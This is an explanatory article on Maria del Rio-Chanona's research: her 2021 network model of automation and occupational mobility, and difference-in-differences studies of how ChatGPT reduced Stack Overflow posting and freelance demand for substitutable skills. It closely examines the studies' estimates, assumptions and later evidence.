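# Maria del Rio-Chanona on generative AI's effects on online knowledge and labor

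## Del Rio-Chanona's work before ChatGPT and the method behind the later studies

R. Maria del Rio-Chanona is a complexity scientist at University College London (UCL) who studies how new technologies change the demand for work. Complexity scientists study the patterns that emerge when large numbers of people, firms or other units interact, usually with networks and computer simulations. Since 2023, del Rio-Chanona and various co-authors have also measured the effects of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write text or code. One of their studies is about the fall in posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and another is about the demand for freelancers. Both use ideas and a statistical method that predate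 ChatGPT.

Del Rio-Chanona studied physics at UNAM, the national university of Mexico, and then took a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford, in the complexity economics group of the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). A postdoctoral fellowship at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, ran from June 2021 to October 2023, and del Rio-Chanona has been on the Hub's external faculty since January 2025. The post at UCL is a lectureship in computer science, equivalent to an assistant professorship. INET Oxford's list of del Rio-Chanona's publications runs to October 2026 and includes papers on the Covid-19 pandemic, the decarbonisation of the US power sector and job changes in Brazil, as well as AI. Every paper has several authors.

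### The 2021 model of automation

*Occupational mobility and automation* (2021), which del Rio-Chanona wrote with Mealy, Mariano Beguerisse-Díaz, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer, examined whether workers who lose their jobs to automation can find others. Earlier forecasts had mostly ignored this question and only given each occupation a risk score. A displaced worker's prospects also depend on which other jobs are within reach and who else is applying for them.

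To find out which jobs workers can move into, the team used the US Current Population Survey to count how many workers moved from each of 464 occupations to each of the others between January 2010 and January 2017. These counts determine the weights of the links in an occupational mobility network. If 100 cashiers changed occupation and 20 of them became receptionists (invented figures), the link from cashier to receptionist has a weight of 0.2. Many people who change jobs stay in the same occupation, so the model also gives each occupation a link to itself. In the 2019 preprint of the same paper, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues set the weight of that link at 0.55 and spread the remaining 0.45 over the links to other occupations.

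The simulation then moves forward in steps of 6.75 weeks. In each step:

1. Some workers lose their jobs. A small share (1.6% in the preprint) goes at random in every occupation. Where an occupation has more jobs, filled and vacant, than employers want, it also sheds about 16% of the excess.
2. Vacancies open by the same logic: a random 1.2% of employment, plus about 16% of any shortfall.
3. Each unemployed worker sends exactly one application. The chance that it goes to a given occupation is proportional to the number of vacancies there multiplied by the weight of the link.
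4. Each vacancy with applicants takes one of them at random. A vacancy without applicants stays open, and workers who were unlucky try again in the next step.

The third rule matters most. Suppose an unemployed worker's own occupation has 10 vacancies, and the only other occupation within reach has 30. The weights are 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 and 30 × 0.45 = 13.5, so the worker applies to the other occupation with a probability of 71%. Workers tend to move to occupations with more vacancies, but only if other workers have made the same move in the past.

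The model represents automation as a change in the number of jobs that employers want in each occupation. The team took the "probability of computerization" that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated for each occupation and treated it as the share of working hours that would disappear, though they acknowledged that the score is about whether automation is technically possible. They then assumed that everyone's working week shrinks until the total number of jobs returns to its original level. An occupation with score *p* therefore ends up with its old number of jobs multiplied by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average score across the workforce. If *m* were 0.5, an occupation with a score of 0.72 would shrink to 56% of its size, and one with a score of 0.1 would grow to 180%. The change follows an S-curve over 30 years, with most of it happening within about ten years.

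So total demand for labour never falls in this model, and unemployment rises anyway, because the new jobs are not where the displaced workers are. To see how much of the rise comes from the network, the team ran the same shock through a hypothetical labour market in which any worker can move to any occupation equally easily:

| | Real mobility network | No barriers between occupations |
|---|---|---|
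| Unemployment before the shock | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at its peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before the shock | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Long-term unemployment at its peak | 2.6% | almost no change |

Long-term here means more than 27 weeks. With the real network the rise in unemployment is 1.4 percentage points, against 0.6 without barriers.

A second set of scores, from Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, produced no noticeable rise in total unemployment because it rates most occupations about alike. If every occupation had the same score, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) in the formula above would equal one everywhere, and no jobs would shift between occupations. Because the model assumes a constant number of jobs, unemployment depends on how unevenly automation affects occupations and hardly at all on its average level. When the team let total demand fall instead, the shock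 displaced more workers in all occupations.

### Equal risk, different unemployment

Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a score of about 0.72. In the simulation, long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by roughly 17% among pharmacy aides. These changes are relative to each occupation's own rate, so a 21% rise would take a rate of 2% to about 2.4%. Pharmacy aides can move fairly easily into occupations with growing demand, as can statistical technicians, another high-risk group whose long-term unemployment falls.

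Childcare workers and electricians, by contrast, have scores below 0.2, yet their long-term unemployment rises because people whose occupations are shrinking can move into theirs and compete for the vacancies. In an account for Oxford's Mathematical Institute, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues called this indirect exposure, because a worker's prospects depend on what happens to neighbouring occupations as well as the worker's own.

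The network also tends to hurt low-wage occupations more than high-wage ones. In *How does automation affect your employment prospects?* (2021), a post for the Institute for the Future of Work, the same five authors attribute this to clustering, since the jobs a displaced low-wage worker can move into also tend to be badly paid and at high risk of automation. This finding can't be assumed to hold for LLMs.

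With the Brynjolfsson scores, the network effects no longer correlate significantly with wages. Exposure scores made for generative AI tend to be highest for high-wage work.

The model reproduces the Beveridge curve, the relation between vacancies and unemployment in which one tends to be low when the other is high. It also reproduces the US curve's anticlockwise loop, which occurs because unemployment at the same vacancy rate is higher during a recovery than it was during the recession. It does both without any change in how well workers and vacancies match. This gives some reason to trust the model's other results, but less than it would if the team had not chosen the parameters to fit the same curve. The team raised the possibility of overfitting themselves and tried a calibration that did not use the curve. The exact numbers changed, but the overall picture stayed the same.

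A later attempt to estimate the parameters faced the same shortage of data. In *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026), including Farmer, used neural networks to recover the original values. Because they had no real time series to fit, they generated their "observed" data by running the model with those values. Their result supports the estimation technique but does not show whether the values describe the American labour market.

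The model also has no wages, so a shortage of workers cannot raise pay and attract applicants, and it treats the whole country as one place. Berryman, Bücker and colleagues, including del Rio-Chanona, later added regions in *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (2025). They again found that occupations with the same change in demand face different unemployment, depending on their position in the network and on demand in neighboring occupations.

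### Exposure, substitution and complementarity

Treating a risk score as lost hours was a simplification, and research on LLMs has had to be more careful. Exposure measures how far AI could technically do or speed up the tasks of an occupation or skill, not whether jobs will be lost. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs* that such measures capture whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens.

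Substitution means the technology does a person's work, as when self-checkout machines replace cashiers. Complementarity means it makes the person more valuable, as an autopilot does for a pilot. An occupation can be highly exposed in either sense.

Complementarity doesn't guarantee more jobs or higher pay, though. If a tool makes every translator twice as fast, clients must buy twice as much translation to keep the same number of translators busy. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that wages can rise when a technology takes over the less expert tasks and demand for specialists grows, and can fall when it lets many more people do expert work.

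### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can simulate the same economy with and without automation, but to measure ChatGPT's effect, they can only observe the world in which OpenAI released it. Difference-in-differences works around this by comparing the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a control group, which researchers assume the event left largely unaffected.

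In an invented example, one website is affected by ChatGPT and another serves as a control. After ChatGPT appears, weekly posts fall from 100 to 70 on the affected site and from 100 to 90 on the control site. Something other than ChatGPT, perhaps the season, seems to have caused the control site's 10% decline. If the affected site had declined only that much, it would have 90 posts a week. Its actual total is about 22% lower than that (1 − 0.70/0.90), so the raw fall of 30% would overstate the effect.

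Real studies cover many sites and weeks, and the figure usually comes from a regression on the logarithm of the number of posts. The regression includes a separate level for each site and a weekly shock common to all sites, and a coefficient *b* measures the extra change at the affected site after the release. In the example, *b* is ln(0.70) − ln(0.90), or about −0.251. The percentage change is 100 × (e^*b* − 1), which is again −22%. Reading *b* directly as a percentage would give −25%. This error is negligible for small effects (a coefficient of −0.05 means −4.9%) but serious for large ones (−0.7 means about −50%).

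The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups would have changed in the same way if the event had not happened. The groups can start at different levels, but according to *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025), the change in the control group must capture every unobserved influence on the outcome except the treatment. Suppose the affected site was already declining and would have fallen to 80 without ChatGPT. The true effect would then be 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%, but the method would still give 22%.

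Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the event, so they look at the period before it. If the two groups moved together for years, the assumption is more believable, though this does not prove it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, also covers sensitivity analyses, which examine what researchers could conclude if the trends diverged in particular ways.

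The estimate also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the affected site falls from 100 posts to 70, while a control site ten times larger falls from 1,000 to 900. In logarithms, the control site's 10% decline implies an expected 90 posts at the affected site, so the relative fall is still 22%. In post counts, the control site lost 100, so a parallel trend would have taken the affected site to zero, and its actual 70 posts would look like a gain of 70. This example is extreme, but *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) states that trends which are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another, and that in most applications the estimate changes with the scale. Percentages seem the natural choice for websites of very different sizes, but the result still depends on that choice.

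*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two further assumptions. The first, no anticipation, is that the event has no effect before it happens. If people had started posting less because they expected ChatGPT, the "before" figure would be too low and the estimated fall would be too small.

The second is no spillover, meaning that what happens to one group must not affect the other. Spillovers can make the estimate too low or too high. If ChatGPT also reduced the control site's posts from 95 to 90, the true fall is 1 − 70/95, or about 26%, and the estimate of 22% is too low. If instead 5 of the control site's 90 posts came from people who had left the affected site, the true fall is 1 − 70/85, or about 18%, and the estimate is too high. The 2021 model shows how easily this could happen in a labour market. In its simulation, automation raises long-term unemployment among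 childcare workers, even though their low automation scores would make them look like a sensible control group for a study of automation.

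## ChatGPT and the fall in Stack Overflow posts, 2023 to 2026

Programmers answer each other's questions publicly on Stack Overflow. Readers vote on the posts, which stay online for anyone who has the same problem later. This makes the exchanges a digital public good, because anyone with an internet connection can read an answer without using it up. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead may get help faster, but nobody else sees the exchange.

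Del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva of LMU Munich and Johannes Wachs of Corvinus University of Budapest studied how much of this public exchange ChatGPT had displaced. They released a preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, in July 2023, and the journal PNAS Nexus published a revised version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, in September 2024.

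### The comparison with four other sites

Stack Overflow had been shrinking for years, from roughly 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022 (a post is a question or an answer). A further fall after November 2022 would therefore not be enough to implicate ChatGPT. The team used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with four sites on which they expected ChatGPT to have less effect:

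- Russian Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site, also deal with programming, but ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. Some people there reached it through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, but the extra hurdle should have slowed adoption.
- Mathematics and MathOverflow deal with university-level and research-level mathematics. Their users could open ChatGPT freely, but the free version did no better than the 20th percentile on advanced high-school mathematics exams, so it was a poor substitute.

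The main analysis covers January 2022 to May 2023, with 48 weeks before the release and 25 after it. The regression is:

log(Posts(*p*, *t*)) = α(*p*) + λ(*t*) + β × Treated(*p*, *t*) + ε(*p*, *t*)

For site *p* in week *t*, α is the site's usual level, λ is the weekly shock common to all five sites, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Treated equals one for Stack Overflow from the week of 27 November 2022 and zero otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

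The preprint used data from January 2019 onward and gave each site its own linear trend. The journal version starts in 2022, which keeps the pandemic surge of 2020 and its reversal out of the main estimate. The choice made little difference. β is −0.170 in the preprint and −0.163 in the journal version, which correspond to falls of 15.6% and 15%.

### A third, 15% or 25%

People who cite the study often mix up three figures:

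| Fall in posts | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About a third | The raw count, from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000 within six months |
| 15% | The average fall relative to the control sites over those six months |
| About 25% | The fall relative to the control sites by the end of April 2023 |

The 25% figure comes from a version of the regression with a separate coefficient for each week. The gap between Stack Overflow and the other sites began to widen steadily about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, as more people started using it, and levelled off in April.

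If 40,000 posts a week is 25% below the level predicted from the control sites, Stack Overflow would have had roughly 53,000 without ChatGPT. ChatGPT would then account for about 13,000 of the weekly drop of 20,000 posts, and the other 7,000 would have been lost anyway.

The preprint's abstract gives 16% and the journal version's gives 25%, although the underlying estimates barely changed. Later writers tend to leave out the comparison. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) cites the study for a 25% drop in posts, but that figure is neither the raw fall nor the average.

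### How firm the estimate is

The standard error of the estimated 15% fall implies a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the coefficient is −0.105, a fall of 10%, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 1% rise. This result fits awkwardly with the proposed mechanism, which begins with a programmer asking ChatGPT instead of posting a question. Answers must have fallen by more than questions did.

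Because Stack Overflow is also the only affected site, β includes the effect of anything else that hit it and none of the others that winter, and the standard errors don't account for this. Researchers sometimes check for this problem by treating each control site in turn as the affected one and counting how often a fall as large appears. With only five sites, Stack Overflow would have a one-in-five chance of showing the largest fall by luck. The control sites are also far smaller, yet the regression gives each site the same weight. Stack Overflow had accumulated 58 million posts and MathOverflow about 300,000.

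Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, which could also have inflated the result. Its weekly posts were falling by about 7,000 a year, and the midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are about eight months apart, so the earlier trend alone would produce a fall of about 8%. If the control sites had not been declining too, about half of the 15% fall could have come from that trend. The preprint's regression accounts for this with site-specific trends and still gives a fall of 15.6%, which eases this concern.

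The Russian and Chinese sites have their own problems. The effect of Russia's invasion of Ukraine is visible in the weekly data from the "before" period. If the invasion reduced Russian posts for only a few months, their recovery would exaggerate Stack Overflow's later fall, whereas a lasting disruption would hide part of it. VPN use, a form of spillover, can hide part of the fall but can't exaggerate it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues got similar results without the two foreign sites, so neither problem explains the finding. However, the comparison then depends on mathematicians alone.

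The team calls its 25% estimate a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the control sites too. That would follow if this spillover were the only source of error, but with only one affected site, it is safer to treat 25% as a plausible estimate that may well be too low.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a marked decline in Stack Overflow questions, without relying on Russian, Chinese or mathematical sites for comparison. They compared daily questions on the 50 most popular topics between October 2022 and mid-March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the decline they found at roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Burtch and colleagues also predicted Stack Overflow's traffic from that of other popular websites and found about a million fewer visitors a day than expected,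 or 12%.

In Stack Overflow's May 2023 survey of 89,184 developers, ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar developers who did not use it, a relative difference of 2.7%. The difference is small, and ChatGPT might not have caused it. The survey may also understate it, because Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels and so missed many people who had already left the site.

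### Who stopped posting

The journal version splits posts by how often their authors had posted before. These estimates leave out Segmentfault, for which the team had no data on users' experience:

| Author's earlier posts | Coefficient | Fall relative to control sites |
|---|---|---|
| None (new users) | −0.083 | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | −0.245 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | −0.254 | 22% |
| More than 100 (experts) | −0.168 | 15% |

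Posting fell least among first-time posters. Burtch and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, and inferred that newer users were leaving.

The findings conflict partly because they use different measures of experience, earlier posts and account age. Someone with three earlier posts may have a young account, and the group with one to ten posts shrank more than the experts did, which alone would raise the average account age. The control groups also differ. If beginners everywhere, including mathematics students, began to ask ChatGPT, a comparison with mathematics sites would subtract that change, while a comparison with the previous year would include it. These differences don't establish what happened to first-time posters, a question del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left to future work.

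Later studies found losses among both newcomers and high-reputation contributors. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Junlei Du and colleagues on seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while committed regulars barely changed. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

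People's behavior on the site also changed. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, separated habitual askers from habitual answerers by their posts in the year before ChatGPT. After its release, the answerers posted fewer answers, probably because an answer earns less recognition when fewer people visit. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly found that experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. The habitual askers asked less and, on average, answered more. Part of this increase is only apparent, because many who had answered only occasionally stopped altogether. The habitual askers' answers also became more like ChatGPT's, and the people who had posted the questions accepted a smaller share of them.

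Some of the remaining posts may be AI-written, even though Stack Overflow banned such answers five days after ChatGPT's release. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, counted 56 words that LLMs overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 other Stack Exchange sites. Use of these words rose about 14% above its earlier trend, compared with at most 7% for any of 1,000 comparable lists of ordinary words. AI-written posts on Stack Overflow would mean that human posting fell by more than the study measured. AI-written posts on the control sites would instead make Stack Overflow's relative fall look too large.

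### Which posts disappeared

The decline appears to extend beyond bad questions, which makes it matter more. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at each post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) five weeks after it appeared. The share of questions with negative scores stayed flat. The share with positive scores rose slightly, mostly at the expense of neutral ones, and scores for answers did not change.

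However, votes reflect how the remaining readers rated the remaining posts, and harder questions don't necessarily get higher scores. Burtch and colleagues found that questions contained more long words after ChatGPT's release. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), from researchers in Graz, found that questions became longer and more difficult. These changes were still small six months after the release, when question length, for instance, had risen by 6% of a standard deviation.

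Posts fell most for the programming languages with the most material for ChatGPT to learn from. Across 69 languages and related tools, those with more projects on the code-sharing site GitHub tended to lose more posts (a correlation of −0.45), and Python and JavaScript were among the worst hit. Developers' salaries in a language made no clear difference. This part of the study has no control sites, because other sites label their posts differently, but the pattern fits people replacing Stack Overflow with an LLM. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously reduce posts about Python more than posts about obscure languages.

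Burtch and colleagues found no detectable decline in Reddit communities devoted to the same topics as Stack Overflow. They attribute this to the Reddit communities' stronger social ties, which a chatbot cannot easily replace. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it against other differences between the two sites, and their data end in March 2023.

### From 40,000 posts a week to under 1,000 questions a month

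Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their comparison beyond May 2023, although they had posting data up to spring 2024, when Stack Overflow was down to about 30,000 posts a week. By then, people in Russia and China could use other LLMs, including open ones, and the models had become much better at mathematics, so posting on the four comparison sites no longer approximated what would have happened without ChatGPT.

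The raw decline went on. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives these monthly totals from Stack Exchange's public database. They count questions only, so they are not comparable with the weekly posts above:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
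| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database omits deleted questions, and moderators have had less time to delete recent ones, so the true decline is probably even steeper.

AI is unlikely to be the only cause. Questions had already fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT, and Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) also attributes the decline to strict moderation, under which nearly half of new users' questions were closed or downvoted. But moderation was already strict in 2014, so it cannot easily explain why a slow decline became a collapse after 2022. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The decline also reinforces itself, since people have less reason to ask when fewer experts are around to answer.

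Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, tried to account for the earlier decline by extending the trend from the two years before ChatGPT. By November 2025, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80% below that projection. The estimate has no control group and assumes that the two-year trend would have continued for three more years, so it should not be read as an update of the 25% figure.

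Han and colleagues also used an LLM, checked against human ratings, to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. But the total shrank so much that, if these shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions would still have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. That drop would support the 2024 paper's claim that ChatGPT displaced more than beginners' material.

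The paper gave two reasons for limited optimism: new users were still posting, and conversations about less common languages seemed likely to continue. Later data weaken both reasons. All 30 languages in Han and colleagues' data declined, though the less common ones did so more slowly, and at 969 questions a month, few new users can still be posting questions.

### The authors' warnings against the evidence of 2026

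Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that the fall in posts could lead to less training data, an advantage for companies that own users' conversations, a loss of public value, and narrower searching.

In INET Oxford's *ChatGPT led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow*, a press release on the study, del Rio-Chanona said that there may not be enough public data to train future models. The team argues that LLMs discourage people from writing the text that models are trained on, and that model-generated text is a poor replacement. They softened the second claim between versions. In the preprint, they wrote that model-generated text cannot train new models effectively, while in the journal version they wrote that it is unlikely to do so and treated mixtures of human and generated data as an open question.

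Models have kept improving so far, even though new questions on Stack Overflow have almost stopped. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. This is strong evidence against the idea that a lack of forum posts would soon stall AI.

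The worry remains for new tools. A programming framework released in 2026 has no back catalogue of Stack Overflow answers, and KIberblick considers it an open question whether models can manage with only documentation and code. Fono and colleagues propose that AI companies send forums the questions their models cannot resolve, without payment on either side, and let the forums choose which to publish. In simulations with real Stack Exchange questions, each side got between 51% and 70% of the benefit it would have had if both had shared all their information. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how much the largest ones still gain from forums.

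The competition argument is that ChatGPT shrinks the public data available to rivals while OpenAI keeps its users' conversations. If this is read as a prediction that OpenAI would lock in its early lead, it has not come true. Anthropic counts some of its own 2026 models among those that advanced the frontier, and KIberblick lists Claude and Copilot alongside ChatGPT as tools programmers now turn to with error messages. The large companies may still have an advantage as a group over newcomers, which have no user conversations to learn from.

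Licensing could add to that advantage. OpenAI made deals with Stack Overflow and Reddit in 2024, and Stack Overflow now advertises its archive as a product for improving AI. But researchers could still download the site's public records in January 2026, and Burtch and colleagues noted that a decline in posting may undermine such deals.

The warning about lost public value has held up best. Stack Overflow's senior vice-president for community objects that predictions of the site's demise confuse a change in how people access knowledge with its disappearance, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The archive is still there, but hardly anyone is adding to it, and outsiders cannot correct wrong or outdated answers given in private chats. Contributors also lose a public record of their skills for employers to see. PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*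 discusses a possible successor, Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents post things they have learned. Programmers do save time, but the studies count posts and visits, so they do not show whether this private gain exceeds the public loss.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether LLMs narrow people's searches. The team argued that LLMs favour established views and well-documented tools, and so discourage people from trying new ones. Han and colleagues found that rarely discussed topics now make up a larger share of Python questions on Stack Overflow. This may not contradict the team's argument, because those may be the questions that chatbots still answer badly. A proper test would need to track which tools programmers choose and what they read, with and without an LLM.

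## ChatGPT and the demand for freelancers, 2022 to 2026

Unlike people who answered questions on Stack Overflow for free, freelancers on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr lose income when a client uses ChatGPT instead of hiring them. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that researchers use these platforms to look for early effects of AI on paid work because contracts there are short and flexible.

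In *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), Teutloff, Einsiedler, Kässi, Braesemann, Mishkin and del Rio-Chanona examined more than 3 million job postings from one large platform, which asked to remain anonymous. Earlier studies had compared a few broad kinds of work. This team wanted to separate the skills for which ChatGPT replaces freelancers from those for which it makes them faster.

### From skill lists to 116 clusters

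Each posting has a list of skill tags, typically five or six, such as "ghostwriting", "ebook" and "creative writing". The team could not simply count tags, because the platform keeps renaming them. "News writing style" was gone by 2023, while "news writing" first appeared in 2022, so a count would show one skill dying and another taking off. The team grouped postings by meaning instead:

1. A language model turned each skill list into 384 numbers, so that lists with similar meanings got similar numbers.
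2. An algorithm grouped postings whose numbers were close together, with at least 1,000 postings to a group. This produced 286 skill clusters.
3. Two of the authors independently labelled the clusters by how LLMs affect them, and kept the 55 labels they were confident about. They used these to develop a prompt with which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled all 286.
4. The team reviewed GPT-4o's labels and reasoning, overruled some, and merged clusters that the renaming had made unstable. That left 116.

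| Label | Meaning | Clusters | Typical skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable | A non-expert with an LLM can do the work about as well as an expert | 12 | Blog writing, translation |
| Complementary | The work still needs an expert, but an LLM at least halves the expert's time | 59 | Web development, JavaScript |
| Unaffected | An LLM saves an expert less than half the time | 45 | Graphic design, illustration |

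GPT-4o matched the human label for 93% of the 55 clusters. Its accuracy on other clusters was probably lower, since the team had tuned the prompt on these 55 and had chosen them because the answer seemed clear. The team judged in 2024 what LLMs could do in November 2022, so hindsight could have influenced them. The "unaffected" label also covers work that a tool speeds up, so design stays in the control group even if a tool cuts a designer's time by 40%.

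### A quarter fewer postings for substitutable skills

The regression is a difference-in-differences on the logarithm of weekly postings, with the unaffected clusters as the control group. Postings for substitutable skills fell by 24% relative to that group. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 37%. For complementary skills, the estimated fall is 5%, with an interval from a 14% fall to a 5% rise.

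A hypothetical translation cluster with 200 postings a week before ChatGPT would have grown to 235 if it had followed unaffected clusters, where postings rose by 17% (a coefficient of 0.16). The coefficient for substitutable skills is −0.28, so the combined coefficient is 0.16 − 0.28 = −0.12, which gives 177 postings. That is 24% below the expected 235 and 11% below the original 200. The paper reports an absolute fall of 7% because it adds −24% and +17%, but percentage changes multiply (1.17 × 0.76 is about 0.89).

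The team had 116 clusters, enough to run a check that the Stack Overflow study had too few sites for. They shuffled the labels at random many times to see how often chance produced a fall this large, and the result remained significant. They found no effect when they tested a false ChatGPT release date of May 2022. Image generators had already appeared by then, so the team also removed graphic design from the control group, and the result barely changed.

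The regression gives every cluster the same weight, so the 24% fall is for a typical substitutable cluster, not for the total number of such postings. Postings in the largest of these clusters, blog writing, fell by 20%. Substitutable clusters made up about 11% of postings in the sample, so losing a quarter of those postings comes to less than 3% of the total.

The estimates for single clusters vary much more:

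| Skill cluster | Change relative to unaffected clusters |
|---|---|
| Writing "about us" pages | −59% |
| Real estate writing | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Machine learning | +24% or +29% |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

The abstract gives 24% for machine learning, but the results section gives 29%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Complexity Science Hub's press release on the study, *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, also gives different figures for "about us" pages (−50%) and Western translation (−30%).

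These numbers are uncertain because, although the three groups moved together on average before ChatGPT, single clusters may already have been growing or shrinking. The most extreme of the 71 noisy estimates are also likely to be exaggerated. The pattern is more credible than the exact percentages. Demand for translation fell more for Western European languages, which LLMs handle best, than for Arabic or Hebrew. Among programming skills, demand fell most for JavaScript, HTML and CSS, and JavaScript was also among the worst-hit languages on Stack Overflow.

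### Short jobs and novices

The fall was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less, which dropped by 25% relative to unaffected work. For longer jobs, the estimates range from −6% to −13%, and none is statistically significant. Teutloff and colleagues describe this as a shift from short gigs to longer projects. Their coefficients imply that longer projects gained share mainly because short ones declined: short substitutable postings fell by about 16% in absolute terms, while longer ones stayed level or rose slightly.

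Clients also state whether they want a novice, an intermediate or a veteran freelancer. Postings for novices rose by about 14% in complementary clusters and by about 34% in unaffected ones, so they fell by 15% in complementary clusters relative to unaffected ones (a coefficient of −0.16). The authors call this a significant contraction, but it is only just significant, and it is one of seven such tests for complementary skills. They suggest that LLMs make a company's junior staff more productive, so that it needs fewer outside novices. They could not test this, because they only had data on the platform.

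For substitutable skills, the relative falls were 17% for novices, 24% for intermediates and 26% for veterans. These differences are well within the margin of error, so they don't establish the press release's claim that experienced workers lost the most.

### Did demand fall, or did supply change?

Postings could have fallen for reasons other than ChatGPT replacing freelancers. For instance, if good translators had left the platform, clients might have stopped looking for them there. The team therefore examined the number of applicants per posting, which rose by 22% relative to unaffected clusters.

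In the invented cluster, suppose each posting drew 20 applicants before ChatGPT. If the cluster had followed the same trend as the unaffected ones, it would have had 235 postings a week with 21.2 applicants each, or about 5,000 applications. Instead, it had 177 postings with 25.9 applicants each, or about 4,600 applications. That total is 8% lower than expected, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Roughly the same number of applications went to fewer jobs, which suggests that demand fell.

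The team had no information on who sent the applications, though, so it could not tell how many freelancers applied. ChatGPT makes proposals easier to write, so fewer freelancers may have sent more of them.

The paper also states that clients' budgets did not change, but its estimate is a 12% fall, with an interval from a 23% fall to a 1% rise, so budgets may have fallen substantially. A cut would be consistent with falling demand and would mean that freelancers lost more income than the number of postings suggests, though the study has no data on what they earned.

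### Why other studies find smaller losses

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 and compared those who offered writing services with those in less affected occupations. Writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%. Freelancers with strong past performance fared no better, and the best may have lost the most.

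Like Teutloff and colleagues, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted postings, and they got a similar figure. They analysed 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023 and found a 21% fall in "automation-prone" work relative to manual-intensive work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, notes that this category includes coding as well as writing. Teutloff and colleagues put most software skills in the complementary group, where they found no significant overall fall. The studies therefore agree more clearly on writing than on programming.

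*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers the longest period, following 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts up to March 2026. Contracts in translation, the most exposed category, fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work.

| Study | Measure | Data end | Relative change in the most affected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job postings | September 2023 | −24% |
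| Demirci and colleagues | Job postings | July 2023 | −21% |
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs per freelancer | April 2023 | −2% |
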